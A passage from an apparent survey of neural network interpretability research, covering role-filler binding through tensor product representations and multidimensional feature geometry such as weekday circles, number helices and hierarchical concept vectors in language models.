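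A test on unseen pairs of square and colour would reveal more about sharing than accuracy does. One could train a TPR probe on every square except D3, and fit the vector for D3 only to tell "mine" from "yours". The probe would then have to predict from the activations when D3 is empty, without any examples of that case. If the directions were unrelated, its predictions should be little better than guesses. Lee and colleagues do not report such a test, although Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory one on other data.

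The method also requires a researcher to know which structure to look for. The rules of Othello supply the squares and colours, but in ordinary text someone has to guess the roles. A wrong guess could hide structure that is there, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the probe's accuracy, which would still be high with enough dimensions. Lee and colleagues do not expect the same configuration to suit other domains, and nested structures would need more than one layer of binding.

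## Role and filler structure in models trained on sequences and text

Lee and colleagues test their choice of roles by reading the Othello board out of an activation. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, and his co-authors instead construct a vector from the roles and fillers in the input, fit it to the network's activation and substitute it for that activation. If the network still produces the right output, the constructed vector contains enough information for the later computation.

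### Replacing the state of a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores what it retains in a single vector, called its state. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained such networks to read up to six digits and then reproduce them from the final state.

They then fitted a TPR to the final states, with the digits as fillers and roles that the researchers chose. They trained the role vectors, the filler vectors and a linear map to make the TPR's output as close as possible to the real state. They then passed this output to the network's original decoder, the part that writes the output sequence, and measured how often the decoder still reproduced the whole sequence, which they call the substitution accuracy.

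Accuracy depended heavily on the roles. For networks that read from left to right, numbering the digits from the left gave 87%, numbering them from the right gave 11%, and combining both numbers, as in "second from the left and third from the right", gave more than 99%. Networks that processed the digits as a tree needed roles for positions in the tree. No set of roles worked for networks that read in both directions, but these had also learned the task less well and reproduced only 83% of the sequences. The failures are reassuring, because a method that fitted every network with any roles could not show which roles a network uses.

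The results for sentences were weaker. McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to four sentence encoders, gave the fitted vectors to classifiers trained on the original encodings, and measured how often the predictions stayed the same. On three of the four tasks, giving every word the same role worked about as well as any other role scheme. This amounts to a bag of words, which records which words occur but not where. Distinct roles clearly helped only on the fourth task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For SPINN, an encoder that processes sentences as trees, 76% of predictions stayed the same with tree positions as roles and 58% with a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that these encoders store a bag of words plus some incomplete structure.

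### Four methods from one fitted code

Zhang and McCoy applied the same idea to recent language models. Their tensor product encoder is a TPR $T$ followed by a linear map, $h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}(T) + b$. They fitted the map and the role and filler vectors to the activations of a frozen network. They began with three types of small recurrent network, trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers from a vocabulary of 20. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97%, and the fitted codes explained an average of 94% of the variation in the states ($R^2$ = 0.94). The lowest $R^2$ was 0.83, for a simple recurrent network that reversed sequences. Its substitution accuracy was still 100%, so the decoder evidently does not need most of what the code leaves out.

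For natural language, they used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student". With 77 occupations for each noun and five verbs, there are 29,645 combinations. They fitted the code to the vectors from three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and to the last-layer activations at the full stop in three language models. The $R^2$ was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the embedding models and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the language models.

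These numbers have a fairly exact meaning because three words determine each sentence completely. The fitted code adds one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object. Unless the fit was poor, the variation it cannot explain, which is 26 to 36% for the language models, must therefore depend on particular combinations of words. Zhang and McCoy suggest that training never optimised activations at the full stop to represent sentences, but it might also be useful for a model to represent a doctor helping a nurse as more than the sum of the three words.

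Their main claim is that one fitted code can explain the success of four familiar methods, starting with analogies. If two number sequences differ only in having a 5 or a 1 in second place, everything else in the two codes cancels:

$$\langle 2\;5\;7\rangle - \langle 2\;1\;7\rangle = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_5 - f_1)\,r_{\text{2nd}}^\top\big) = \langle 3\;5\;0\rangle - \langle 3\;1\;0\rangle .$$

Each bracket stands for the network's state for that sequence. The network's actual states satisfied such equations well. In 99.2% of tests on number sequences, the state closest to the predicted one belonged to the right sequence. Offsets that Zhang and McCoy calculated from the fitted code, without running the network on the second pair, worked at least as well.

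The linear probes constructed by unbinding were nearly as accurate as trained ones in most cases. But for the subject of a sentence in the embedding model ModernBERT, their accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe. Both kinds did badly on the first number in one of the reversing networks (57% and 59%), even though the decoder reproduced every sequence correctly. A probe has to read the number despite the part of the state that the code does not explain, which a linear probe may be unable to remove.

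For sparse autoencoders, they made one feature for each of the 159 pairs of word and role, such as "actor as subject". They scored each feature by how often it was more active on a random sentence containing its pair than on a random sentence without it. The constructed features scored at least 94.9% for every model. Unsupervised autoencoders averaged between 72.5% and 97.9%, and ones trained with the correct labels at least 97.3%.

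The constructed autoencoder for OLMo-2 also reconstructed 98% of the variation in the activations, although the fitted code it was based on explained only 64%. It can do this because it takes the real activation as input and gives each feature a variable strength, whereas the code only marks a pair as present or absent. Its good reconstruction is therefore not evidence for the code. Many other sets of 159 directions might reconstruct the activations well, and Zhang and McCoy do not report a comparison with any.

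The last method was activation patching. The model read "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the researchers changed one activation to make it continue with "linguist". Standard patching copies the activation from a run with the linguist as subject. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change as

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}})\,r_{\text{subject}}^\top\big).$$

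They compared the two methods at every layer and at all 14 token positions. The correlation between the methods' effects was above 0.999 in OLMo-2 13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

All four derivations also work with unrelated pair directions. In the analogy, for example, one can replace the middle expression with $p_{\text{2nd},5} - p_{\text{2nd},1}$ and leave everything else unchanged. The patching result requires even fewer assumptions. In a dataset with every combination of words, the best-fitting difference between "linguist" and "actor" as subjects is the difference between two mean activations, which a researcher could calculate without assuming any role and filler structure.

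Zhang and McCoy see the constructed probes as a hint of shared fillers, because the same filler vectors are used for every role. But their role and filler vectors always had enough dimensions to reproduce any set of pair directions. The patching study used 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles, with 82 words and three roles. The other sentence fits used 128 or 256 dimensions for fillers and four for roles. The number sequence fits used 64 dimensions for each, with 20 numbers, nine roles and a few special tokens. The four results show that activations are roughly sums of pair directions, but not that the pair directions share parts.

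### Pairs left out of the fit

Unseen pairs provide a better test of sharing. In an appendix, Zhang and McCoy chose one number for each of the six positions and removed every sequence with that number in that position from the fitting data. They then tested the fitted codes on 5,000 sequences with at least one such pair:

| Network | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100.0% | 100.0% |
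| LSTM | 96.3% | 94.6% |
| GRU, another recurrent type | 82.3% | 91.0% |

They describe the LSTM and GRU results as above 90%. The average was above 90%, but the result for the GRU that copied was not. For sentences, they withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role. The embedding models' average $R^2$ was 0.95 on sentences with a withheld pair and 0.97 on the rest.

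A code without binding can sometimes succeed on unseen pairs by elimination, so a high score on them is still not quite enough to show binding. Suppose the fit never included a 2 in first place. The missing direction could be estimated by adding an average vector for "2" to an average vector for "first place", which is the additive scheme that cannot record which animal is on top. For the sequence 2, 1, 7, the code would then contain a 1 in second place, a 7 in third place and a 2 somewhere. Only first place is left, so the decoder can still get the sequence right. If the sequence contained two unseen pairs, the code would fit two arrangements equally well.

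McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning to set a baseline in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. With $n$ unseen pairs, there are $n!$ ways to match the leftover items to the leftover places, so a code without systematic binding has at most a 1 in $n!$ chance of being right.

This baseline is high for the number sequences. If Zhang and McCoy drew sequences at random and kept those with an unseen pair, about 88% of those kept contained only one such pair. Perfect elimination would then score about 94% overall, which is also the average of the six results in the table. The two simple recurrent networks still score higher, but the other four results are not clearly above the baseline. The baseline is generous because it assumes that a fitted code would learn to use elimination, which is not guaranteed.

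McCoy and colleagues ran harder tests on a wider range of models. They trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave up to six letters, and studied seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They gave the language models lists such as "lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber" and recorded the activation at the full stop. Because the language models had no task, they trained a separate network to write out the list from that activation. They then gave this network the fitted TPR in place of the activation.

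Shorter role and filler vectors would stop the fit from learning a separate direction for every pair, but vectors that are too short could miss real structure. They therefore added a penalty to the fitting error. If $f_{j,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the vector for filler $j$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_k \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j f_{j,k}^2}\,,$$

with a matching term for the roles. A dimension adds nothing to the penalty if it is zero for every filler, so training abandons the dimensions it can do without. The remaining vectors may then be too short to be independent, and the directions for seen pairs start to constrain those for unseen ones.

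The table gives the accuracy on the unseen pairs that they used to choose $\lambda$, in examples with the stated number of such pairs.

| Model and task | Unseen pairs | Best without binding | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B, word lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, word lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| OLMo-2 13B, word lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| GRU, interleaving letters | 2 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
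| GPT-OSS-20B, running code | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |

The first three rows are the best evidence so far for shared parts in a language model. When all five words were new in their positions, the fitted code got nearly nine in ten lists right with the penalty and none without it. If the direction for "lion in third place" were unrelated to the directions for "lion" in other places, no penalty could have made it predictable.

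Since these pairs also helped to choose $\lambda$, the figures may slightly overstate how well the method works. But McCoy and colleagues also tested it on separate unseen pairs and again found results well above the baseline in all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases. They also applied the method to networks they had built with or without systematic binding. It predicted unseen pairs only in the networks with binding, so the structure it finds isn't simply an artifact of the fitting procedure.

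The fit beat the baseline on all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. It also failed to beat the baseline on average for one of the letter networks, a standard transformer that interleaved letters. A successful fit does not identify the kind of binding, because the same fit would also work if the network used matrix binding or another compressed TPR.

McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the fit. The language models may have seen "lion" in third place many times during training, so the test shows that the directions for familiar pairs follow a pattern, but it doesn't show that a model can handle a new pair. Networks often fail on new pairs. For example, Kim and Linzen (2020) found that networks that had met the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may arrange the vectors only for combinations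 that occur in the data. Training could arrange word vectors so that "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen", but if "queen" never appeared in training, its vector would be arbitrary.

### Word order or grammar

If a model has roles, they may not be the ones a linguist would choose. McCoy and colleagues fitted codes to the full stops of more varied sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". They compared roles based on a word's position from both ends of the sentence with roles based on its place in the grammatical structure. The position roles worked considerably better in all seven language models.

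Adding more roles does not by itself produce a better fit. In the letter tasks, a scheme that defines each letter's role by its two neighbours has 729 roles and always did worse than the two-sided position scheme, which has 21. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a bag of letters, which ignores position, was enough.

The fitted codes for full stops were sometimes easier to decode than the real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the separate network recovered 71% of the varied sentences from the real activations but 96% from the fitted codes, which it had never seen in training. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic structure but realises it imperfectly, and that the fitted code is a cleaner version of that structure. This supports Smolensky's position that networks only approximate symbol systems, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a successful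 network would have to implement one.

Part of the gap may arise simply because the fitted code receives the words and their positions directly, so it can include a word that the real activation no longer records clearly. McCoy and colleagues caution that a successful fit may contain more than the model does. The result is good evidence that the separate network relies on a sum of pair directions, but the 96% figure doesn't measure what GPT-OSS has stored.

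That experiment also doesn't show that a language model uses the code, because a newly trained network read it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, executing short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced its vectors with fitted codes at every token in the variable part of the input, in all 25 layers. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in the list called x". With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on every task.

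They then edited single parts of the input's representation. To replace 3 with 8 in $-2 + 3 \times -4$, they subtracted the fitted vector for 3 in its role and added the one for 8, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. They also kept the filler and changed its role. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective, so the model should continue as if the economists were polite. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

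A list of pair directions would allow the same edits, so these successes do not add to the evidence for shared parts. They do help to settle which roles GPT-OSS uses in these tasks. McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place in a sentence:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian |
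| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian |

The first edit moves the adjective from a phrase describing the subject to the object, and the second moves it from the object to a phrase describing the object. In all eight comparisons of this kind, each vector worked much better on its own sentence than on the other, though the difference varied in size. If the model's roles were just positions in the word order, the vector for the first edit would also have worked on the second sentence.

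So the activations at full stops mainly follow word order, while the same model's vectors during a grammatical task also follow grammar. The two findings are compatible, because a model that has just read an isolated sentence does not need to work out how to make it passive. But roles found at one token or in one task may not hold for others.

### Binding spread over several tokens

A code for one activation can miss binding that depends on several tokens. In the GPT-OSS experiments, the researchers normally edited a word's traces both at the word itself and at later tokens. When they edited only the word's own token, replacing a filler worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while its place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow. A probe fitted to one token could identify the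 word correctly but represent the structure poorly.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways models could store a relation between tokens. In one, two token vectors $t_i$ and $t_j$ are related if $t_i \approx A t_j + b$, where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ depend only on the relation. The linear maps between a musician and an instrument have the same form. Checking whether the relation holds requires both vectors.

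Another possibility is to give related tokens a matching label. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) call such a label a binding ID. Take the sentence "The spy has the red box and the poet has the blue box". A simple version of the idea gives the activations

$$t_{\text{spy}} = v_{\text{spy}} + b_1,\quad t_{\text{red}} = v_{\text{red}} + b_1,\quad t_{\text{poet}} = v_{\text{poet}} + b_2,\quad t_{\text{blue}} = v_{\text{blue}} + b_2 .$$

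To find the owner of the blue box, the model matches the label at "blue" to the person with the same label. Even a very flexible probe could not, in general, read "poet" from the activation at "blue", because that activation contains only the colour and $b_2$. $b_2$ has no meaning on its own, since in another sentence it could link a goose to a pond. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as encoding "not by value, but by reference", and they warn that researchers searching for interpretable features could find such vectors and see no meaning in them.

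Fitting a TPR instead assumes that a single vector combines a word with a role that has a fixed meaning, such as "adjective of the object". An intervention could distinguish this and other accounts from binding IDs. Suppose a researcher adds $b_2 - b_1$ to the activation at "red" and $b_1 - b_2$ to the one at "blue", before any other token attends to them. If the model matches labels, it should now answer that the spy has the blue box, even though both colours are unchanged. If it instead pairs the second person with the second box by their order in the sentence, or if the activation at "blue" already includes the poet, the answer should stay the same.

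A model might use more than one of these methods, or different ones for different sentences. Researchers have studied which methods models use for entities in text, for example in *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2026), and for variables in code. The weak effect of changing a role at one token in GPT-OSS does not rule out labels. Relabelling a token should be enough if no other token carries the old label, but later tokens may already have copied information about it, and the local edits left those copies in place. The fitted role vectors were also not designed to isolate a label.

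Parse trees are an older example of structure that needs more than one token. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019) recovered these distances from pairs of token vectors in a middle layer of BERT.

It is easy to construct vectors with this property. In "The spy helped the poet", "helped" is the root, both nouns depend on it, and each "the" depends on its noun. Give each of the four links its own direction $e_1, \dots, e_4$, all of length 1 and at right angles, and represent a word by the sum of the links between it and the root:

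| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| helped | $0$ |
| spy | $e_1$ |
| The (spy) | $e_1 + e_2$ |
| poet | $e_3$ |
| the (poet) | $e_3 + e_4$ |

The squared distance between the first "The" and "poet" is $|e_1 + e_2 - e_3|^2 = 3$, which matches the three links through "spy" and "helped". This works for any tree, because the links two words share cancel when we subtract their vectors.

Distances alone don't specify roles, though. "Spy" and "poet" are each one link from "helped" whether the spy helped the poet or the poet helped the spy. To distinguish the two sentences, a model also has to record the type or direction of each link.

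The BERT result may be compatible with the finding that full stops mainly record word order, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies examined different vectors. Hewitt and Manning compared the vectors of individual words in BERT, where every token can use information from the whole sentence, while McCoy and colleagues reconstructed the sentence from one vector at its end. A language model could keep the tree in the relations between its word vectors and still store little more than word order in the vector at the full stop.

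## Features that need more than one direction

Binding relates separate items, such as a word and its place in a sentence, but a single feature can also have internal structure. The days of the week follow one another in a cycle, and the numbers from 0 to 99 have both an order and a repeating last digit. One direction for each value is enough to read such a feature, but a list of these directions doesn't record how the values are related.

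### When a feature is irreducible

A feature that takes up two dimensions may just be two ordinary features side by side, like a city's latitude and longitude. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define when the dimensions belong together. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions:

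- **Separable:** $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are their example.
- **Mixture:** the data fall into separate cases, and in one of them $b$ stays at zero. A set of dog breeds with one direction each is a mixture, because a dog has only one breed.

If no rotation and shift can do this, the feature is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible because their two coordinates are not independent (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

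If each day of the week is an exact point, a line through two of the seven points holds two sevenths of the data, so the definition, taken literally, makes the days a mixture. Engels and colleagues use graded scores instead. One measures how much information $a$ still gives about $b$ after the best rotation, and the other measures the largest share of the data that fits into a narrow band around a line. They applied both scores to 1,000 groups of similar directions from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable groups.

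### Seven days on a circle

In all three groups, the values lie around a circle in the right order. An ideal version for weekdays puts day $k$, counting from Monday as 0, at

$$h_k = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\big).$$

Monday is then at $(1, 0)$, Wednesday at $(-0.22, 0.97)$, Friday at $(-0.90, -0.43)$ and Sunday at $(0.62, -0.78)$. Moving forward by two days turns the circle by two sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees:

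$$h_{k+2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix} h_k .$$

The same matrix takes Monday to Wednesday and Friday to Sunday. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, because the step from Monday to Wednesday is $(-1.22, 0.97)$ and the step from Friday to Sunday is $(1.52, -0.35)$. The steps average to exactly zero over all seven days, so a difference of means would not find a "two days later" direction.

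All seven day vectors have the same length, so probes that use them as weights always pick the right day, as they did for the digits on the prism. But they would also do so if the model had placed the days around the circle in a scrambled order, or at right angles to one another in seven dimensions. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model arranges the days in order. Seeing the order requires comparing the probes' weights with each other.

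### Moving a day around the circle

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

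They took the activations at the day's token, reduced them to the five axes of greatest variation and fitted two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. To intervene, they replaced the day's point in this plane with the point for another day and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five axes. At layer 8 of Mistral, the score for the new answer exceeded the score for the old one by 2.58 on average.

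Engels and colleagues also moved the point inside and outside the circle, where no real day lies. The results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. In a late layer, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, so the circle can also represent times between the seven points.

The interventions averaged out everything outside the plane, so they show that changing the activation within the plane is enough to change the answer, but they don't rule out another copy of the day elsewhere in the activation. They also don't show that the model gets from Monday to Wednesday by rotating around the circle. A network could read the day from its angle, look up the answer in some other way, and write it out again.

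### Numbers on a helix

A number can have both a size and a position in a cycle. A helix represents both:

$$h_v = W\,\big(v,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{10}\big)^\top ,$$

where $W$ is a matrix that places the helix in activation space. The numbers 23 and 33 are at the same angle, one full turn apart, so one linear probe can read the size and two others the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported a helix with several periods for the numbers in two-digit addition. They found it in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and supported it with activation patching.

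Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested such shapes much more strictly in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, using GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They defined 108 concepts that occur in adding or multiplying two-digit numbers, such as digits, carries and partial products. For each concept, layer and model, they tested whether the concept could be decoded, what shape it formed, whether the shape belonged to that concept or a related one, and whether the model's answer depended on it. They repeated every test with three ways of preprocessing the activations, which is why the numbers of cases in the table are large.

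| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can a linear method decode the concept? | Yes in 89% of 1,620 cases without preprocessing |
| Which shape fits best? | A ribbon in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, a torus in 230 and a plain helix in 2 |
| Does the shape belong to the concept? | Yes in 253 of 1,330 cases |
| Does the answer depend on it? | Yes in about 42% of the same 1,330 cases |
| All four tests passed | 46 of the 1,330 cases |

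A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. The plain helix is a special case of the ribbon, so this result refines the earlier finding, as Kumar and colleagues say. The refinement may be small, because their measure of evidence grows with the number of problems, and with thousands of problems even a slight change of radius can decide the comparison.

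It is harder to tell whether a shape belongs to the concept being probed or to a related one. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the product $3 \times 7 = 21$ determines the last digit of the answer, so a probe for the last digit could be detecting the shape of that smaller product. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. If the evidence for a shape fell or stayed the same, they counted the shape as inherited, which happened in all 30 tests of the last digit in multiplication. This rule is strict, because a shape can lose some of its evidence and still be far better supported than the alternative. The finding that 81% of shapes count as inherited is good evidence that the concepts share directions, but it doesn't show that that many concepts lack a shape of their own.

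Erasing all the directions that separate a concept's values reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Erasing only the directions that the shape occupies, at most five, reduced it by 7.7 points. The shape's few directions therefore account for most of the effect, at least at the equals sign, the only token where directions were erased. A 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. If that is right, Llama may do weekday arithmetic without rotating a seven-day circle.

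### Counting along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on text with a fixed line width, where the model has to predict when a line will break. The model keeps a running count of the characters in the line, and the activations for successive counts trace a curve. Attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line width.

One possible reason a model bends a simple count into a curve is that points on a straight line are hard to single out. A weighted sum rises or falls steadily along a line, so one threshold can separate high counts from low ones but can't pick out 40 alone. On a curve that keeps bending the same way, like part of a circle, each point lies farther in some direction than all the others, so a single threshold can isolate it.

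In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of an ordered feature and counted the axes needed to cover 90% of the variation among the averages.

| Feature | Probe's score on held-out data | Axes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 98–100% | 1 |
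| Depth of nested brackets | 53–57% | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

They describe the first two as one-dimensional manifolds like the one in Claude. The case for brackets is weak. The probes scored at least 99% on the examples they were fitted to, but little more than half that on new ones. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 differed clearly. A single outlier can put almost all the variation on one axis, so the "manifold" there could be little more than a detector for the absence of open brackets. Also, if one axis covers more than 90% of the variation, the points are close to a straight line, which one direction can describe quite well.

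A probe could partly predict a number's order of magnitude, but the averages for this feature followed no clear sequence. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the current token alone almost determines the value.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between the values, on a scale where 0 means the distances keep their proportions. For indentation, the highest value was 0.80 in Qwen but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, although probes read the indentation equally well in all three. The models may therefore process the same feature differently. Exchanging the three main directions between tokens with different values harmed the probes more than 28 times as much as exchanging random directions. They did not test whether the exchange changed what the models wrote.

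### Distance along a manifold

If a feature's values lie on a curve, the distance that matters is often the distance along it. According to Bassi and Tomar, Modell and colleagues argue that cosine similarity encodes this distance. On the weekday circle, for example, the cosine similarities between Monday and the next three days are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90. These correspond to angles of 51, 103 and 154 degrees, or one, two and three steps around the circle.

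On other curves, cosine similarity gives the distance directly only for points close together. On a helix whose circular part is much larger than its linear part, 23 is more similar to 33 than to 28, although 28 is nearer along the curve. One can still find the distance by adding up small steps. For activations of length 1, the length of the path through $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n$ is

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(h_i, h_{i+1})} ,$$

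because each term is the straight-line distance between two neighbouring points.

Yao and colleagues' point about coordinates also applies to the circle of days. Stretching one axis turns the circle into an ellipse, which changes the cosine similarities between the days but keeps their cyclic order. Researchers therefore have to check, for each model, whether cosine similarity measures distance well.

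### A map of the night sky

A manifold can also be a surface. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, asked whether models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. They put the names of 188 objects into 25 phrases that didn't mention coordinates, such as "stargazers spot X right beside", and gave the resulting 4,700 prompts to seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

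They reduced the activations at the last token to the eight axes of greatest variation. For each object, they fitted a linear regression to all the other objects and used it to predict the three coordinates of the object's position on a sphere of radius 1. In six of the seven models, the regression explained 65 to 85% of the variation in position at the best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this accuracy, since the regression has only 27 adjustable numbers.

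The activations could instead contain a flat star chart, which has to cut the sky somewhere and so puts some neighbouring stars on opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested for a coordinate that jumps at this cut and found no sign of one. If the model stored positions in space, a star's distance from the centre of the model's sphere should match its real distance from Earth, but the two did not consistently match.

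It is unclear whether or how the models use the sphere, and the study included no interventions to test this. The models are much more accurate than the sphere when they are asked for coordinates directly and allowed to reason. gpt-oss-120b, the one model without a clear sphere, placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree this way. The sphere was also much weaker with prompts about other topics, such as a star's age. Leaving out one object at a time is a fairly weak test, because Orion stays in the data when Betelgeuse, one of its stars, is left out. The arrangement could reflect which names appear together in text, a possibility that Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open.

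### Codes that use magnitude

These shapes are all curved, but linear probes can still read positions on them. Two weighted sums recover a point on the weekday circle, and three recover a point on the sky sphere. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more strongly nonlinear code in GRU networks. Lee, Canby and colleagues list it as an "onion" representation because the network encodes a token's position in concentric layers.

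A toy version with one number shows the problem. Suppose a network has to remember two symbols, each either A (1) or B (−1). It writes the first at full size and the second at a tenth of the size, so that $h = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$:

| First symbol | Second symbol | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.1 |
| A | B | 0.9 |
| B | A | −0.9 |
| B | B | −1.1 |

The sign of $h$ gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates between A and B down the column, so no single threshold on $h$ can separate them. The network can still recover the second symbol by subtracting 1 or −1, according to the first symbol, which leaves 0.1 or −0.1. This operation is nonlinear because the amount subtracted depends on the sign of $h$.

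The activation is still a sum with one term per symbol. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the toy code is a linear representation without linear accessibility. A good fit by a sum of pair directions, like those Zhang and McCoy obtained for recurrent networks, therefore cannot rule out this kind of code. Such a code could explain why linear probes did badly on the first number in one of those networks, but so might other kinds of interference.

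### Categories and their members

Related features can also share structure. A bird is an animal, so the vector for "bird" might contain the vector for "animal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2024 theory of gender and language directions to such hierarchies. The earlier theory required pairs like "king" and "queen", but "animal" has no counterpart.

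They again work at the final layer, in coordinates where the reading and steering directions are the same. Let $g(y)$ be the vector for the word $y$. Adding the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to a context should make every animal word more likely without favouring owls over dogs. This requires $\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot g(y)$ to be the same for all animal words and, with a suitable choice of origin, 0 for all other words. This condition fixes the vector's length as well as its direction, so such vectors can be added and subtracted.

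Let "owl" be $(1, 1, -1)$, "dog" $(1, -1, 1)$ and "stone" $(0, 0, 0)$. The following vectors then have the right properties:

| Vector added to the context | Change for "owl" | Change for "dog" | Change for "stone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal $= (1, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird $= (1, 1, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal $= (1, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bird − animal $= (0, 1, 0)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row turns other animals into birds and is at a right angle to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that this holds whenever such vectors exist:

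$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0 .$$

If the dot product were not zero, adding the animal vector would also change the odds that the model picks a bird over other animals. A category with several members, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, is represented by a polytope, a solid whose corners are the members' vectors.

They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into hierarchies. Vectors fitted to 70% of a group's words usually also separated the other 30% from random words, and results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation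 of 1.22, so the odds between individual reptiles and mammals often changed considerably, even though the changes nearly cancelled on average.

### Do nonsense categories look the same?

Golechha and Schoots (2024) objected in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* that the same patterns appear where there is no hierarchy. Using Park and colleagues' code, they got similar plots for emotions, including joy and sadness, and for categories filled with unrelated words. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced the model's word vectors with random ones in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, and the right angles and polytopes remained.

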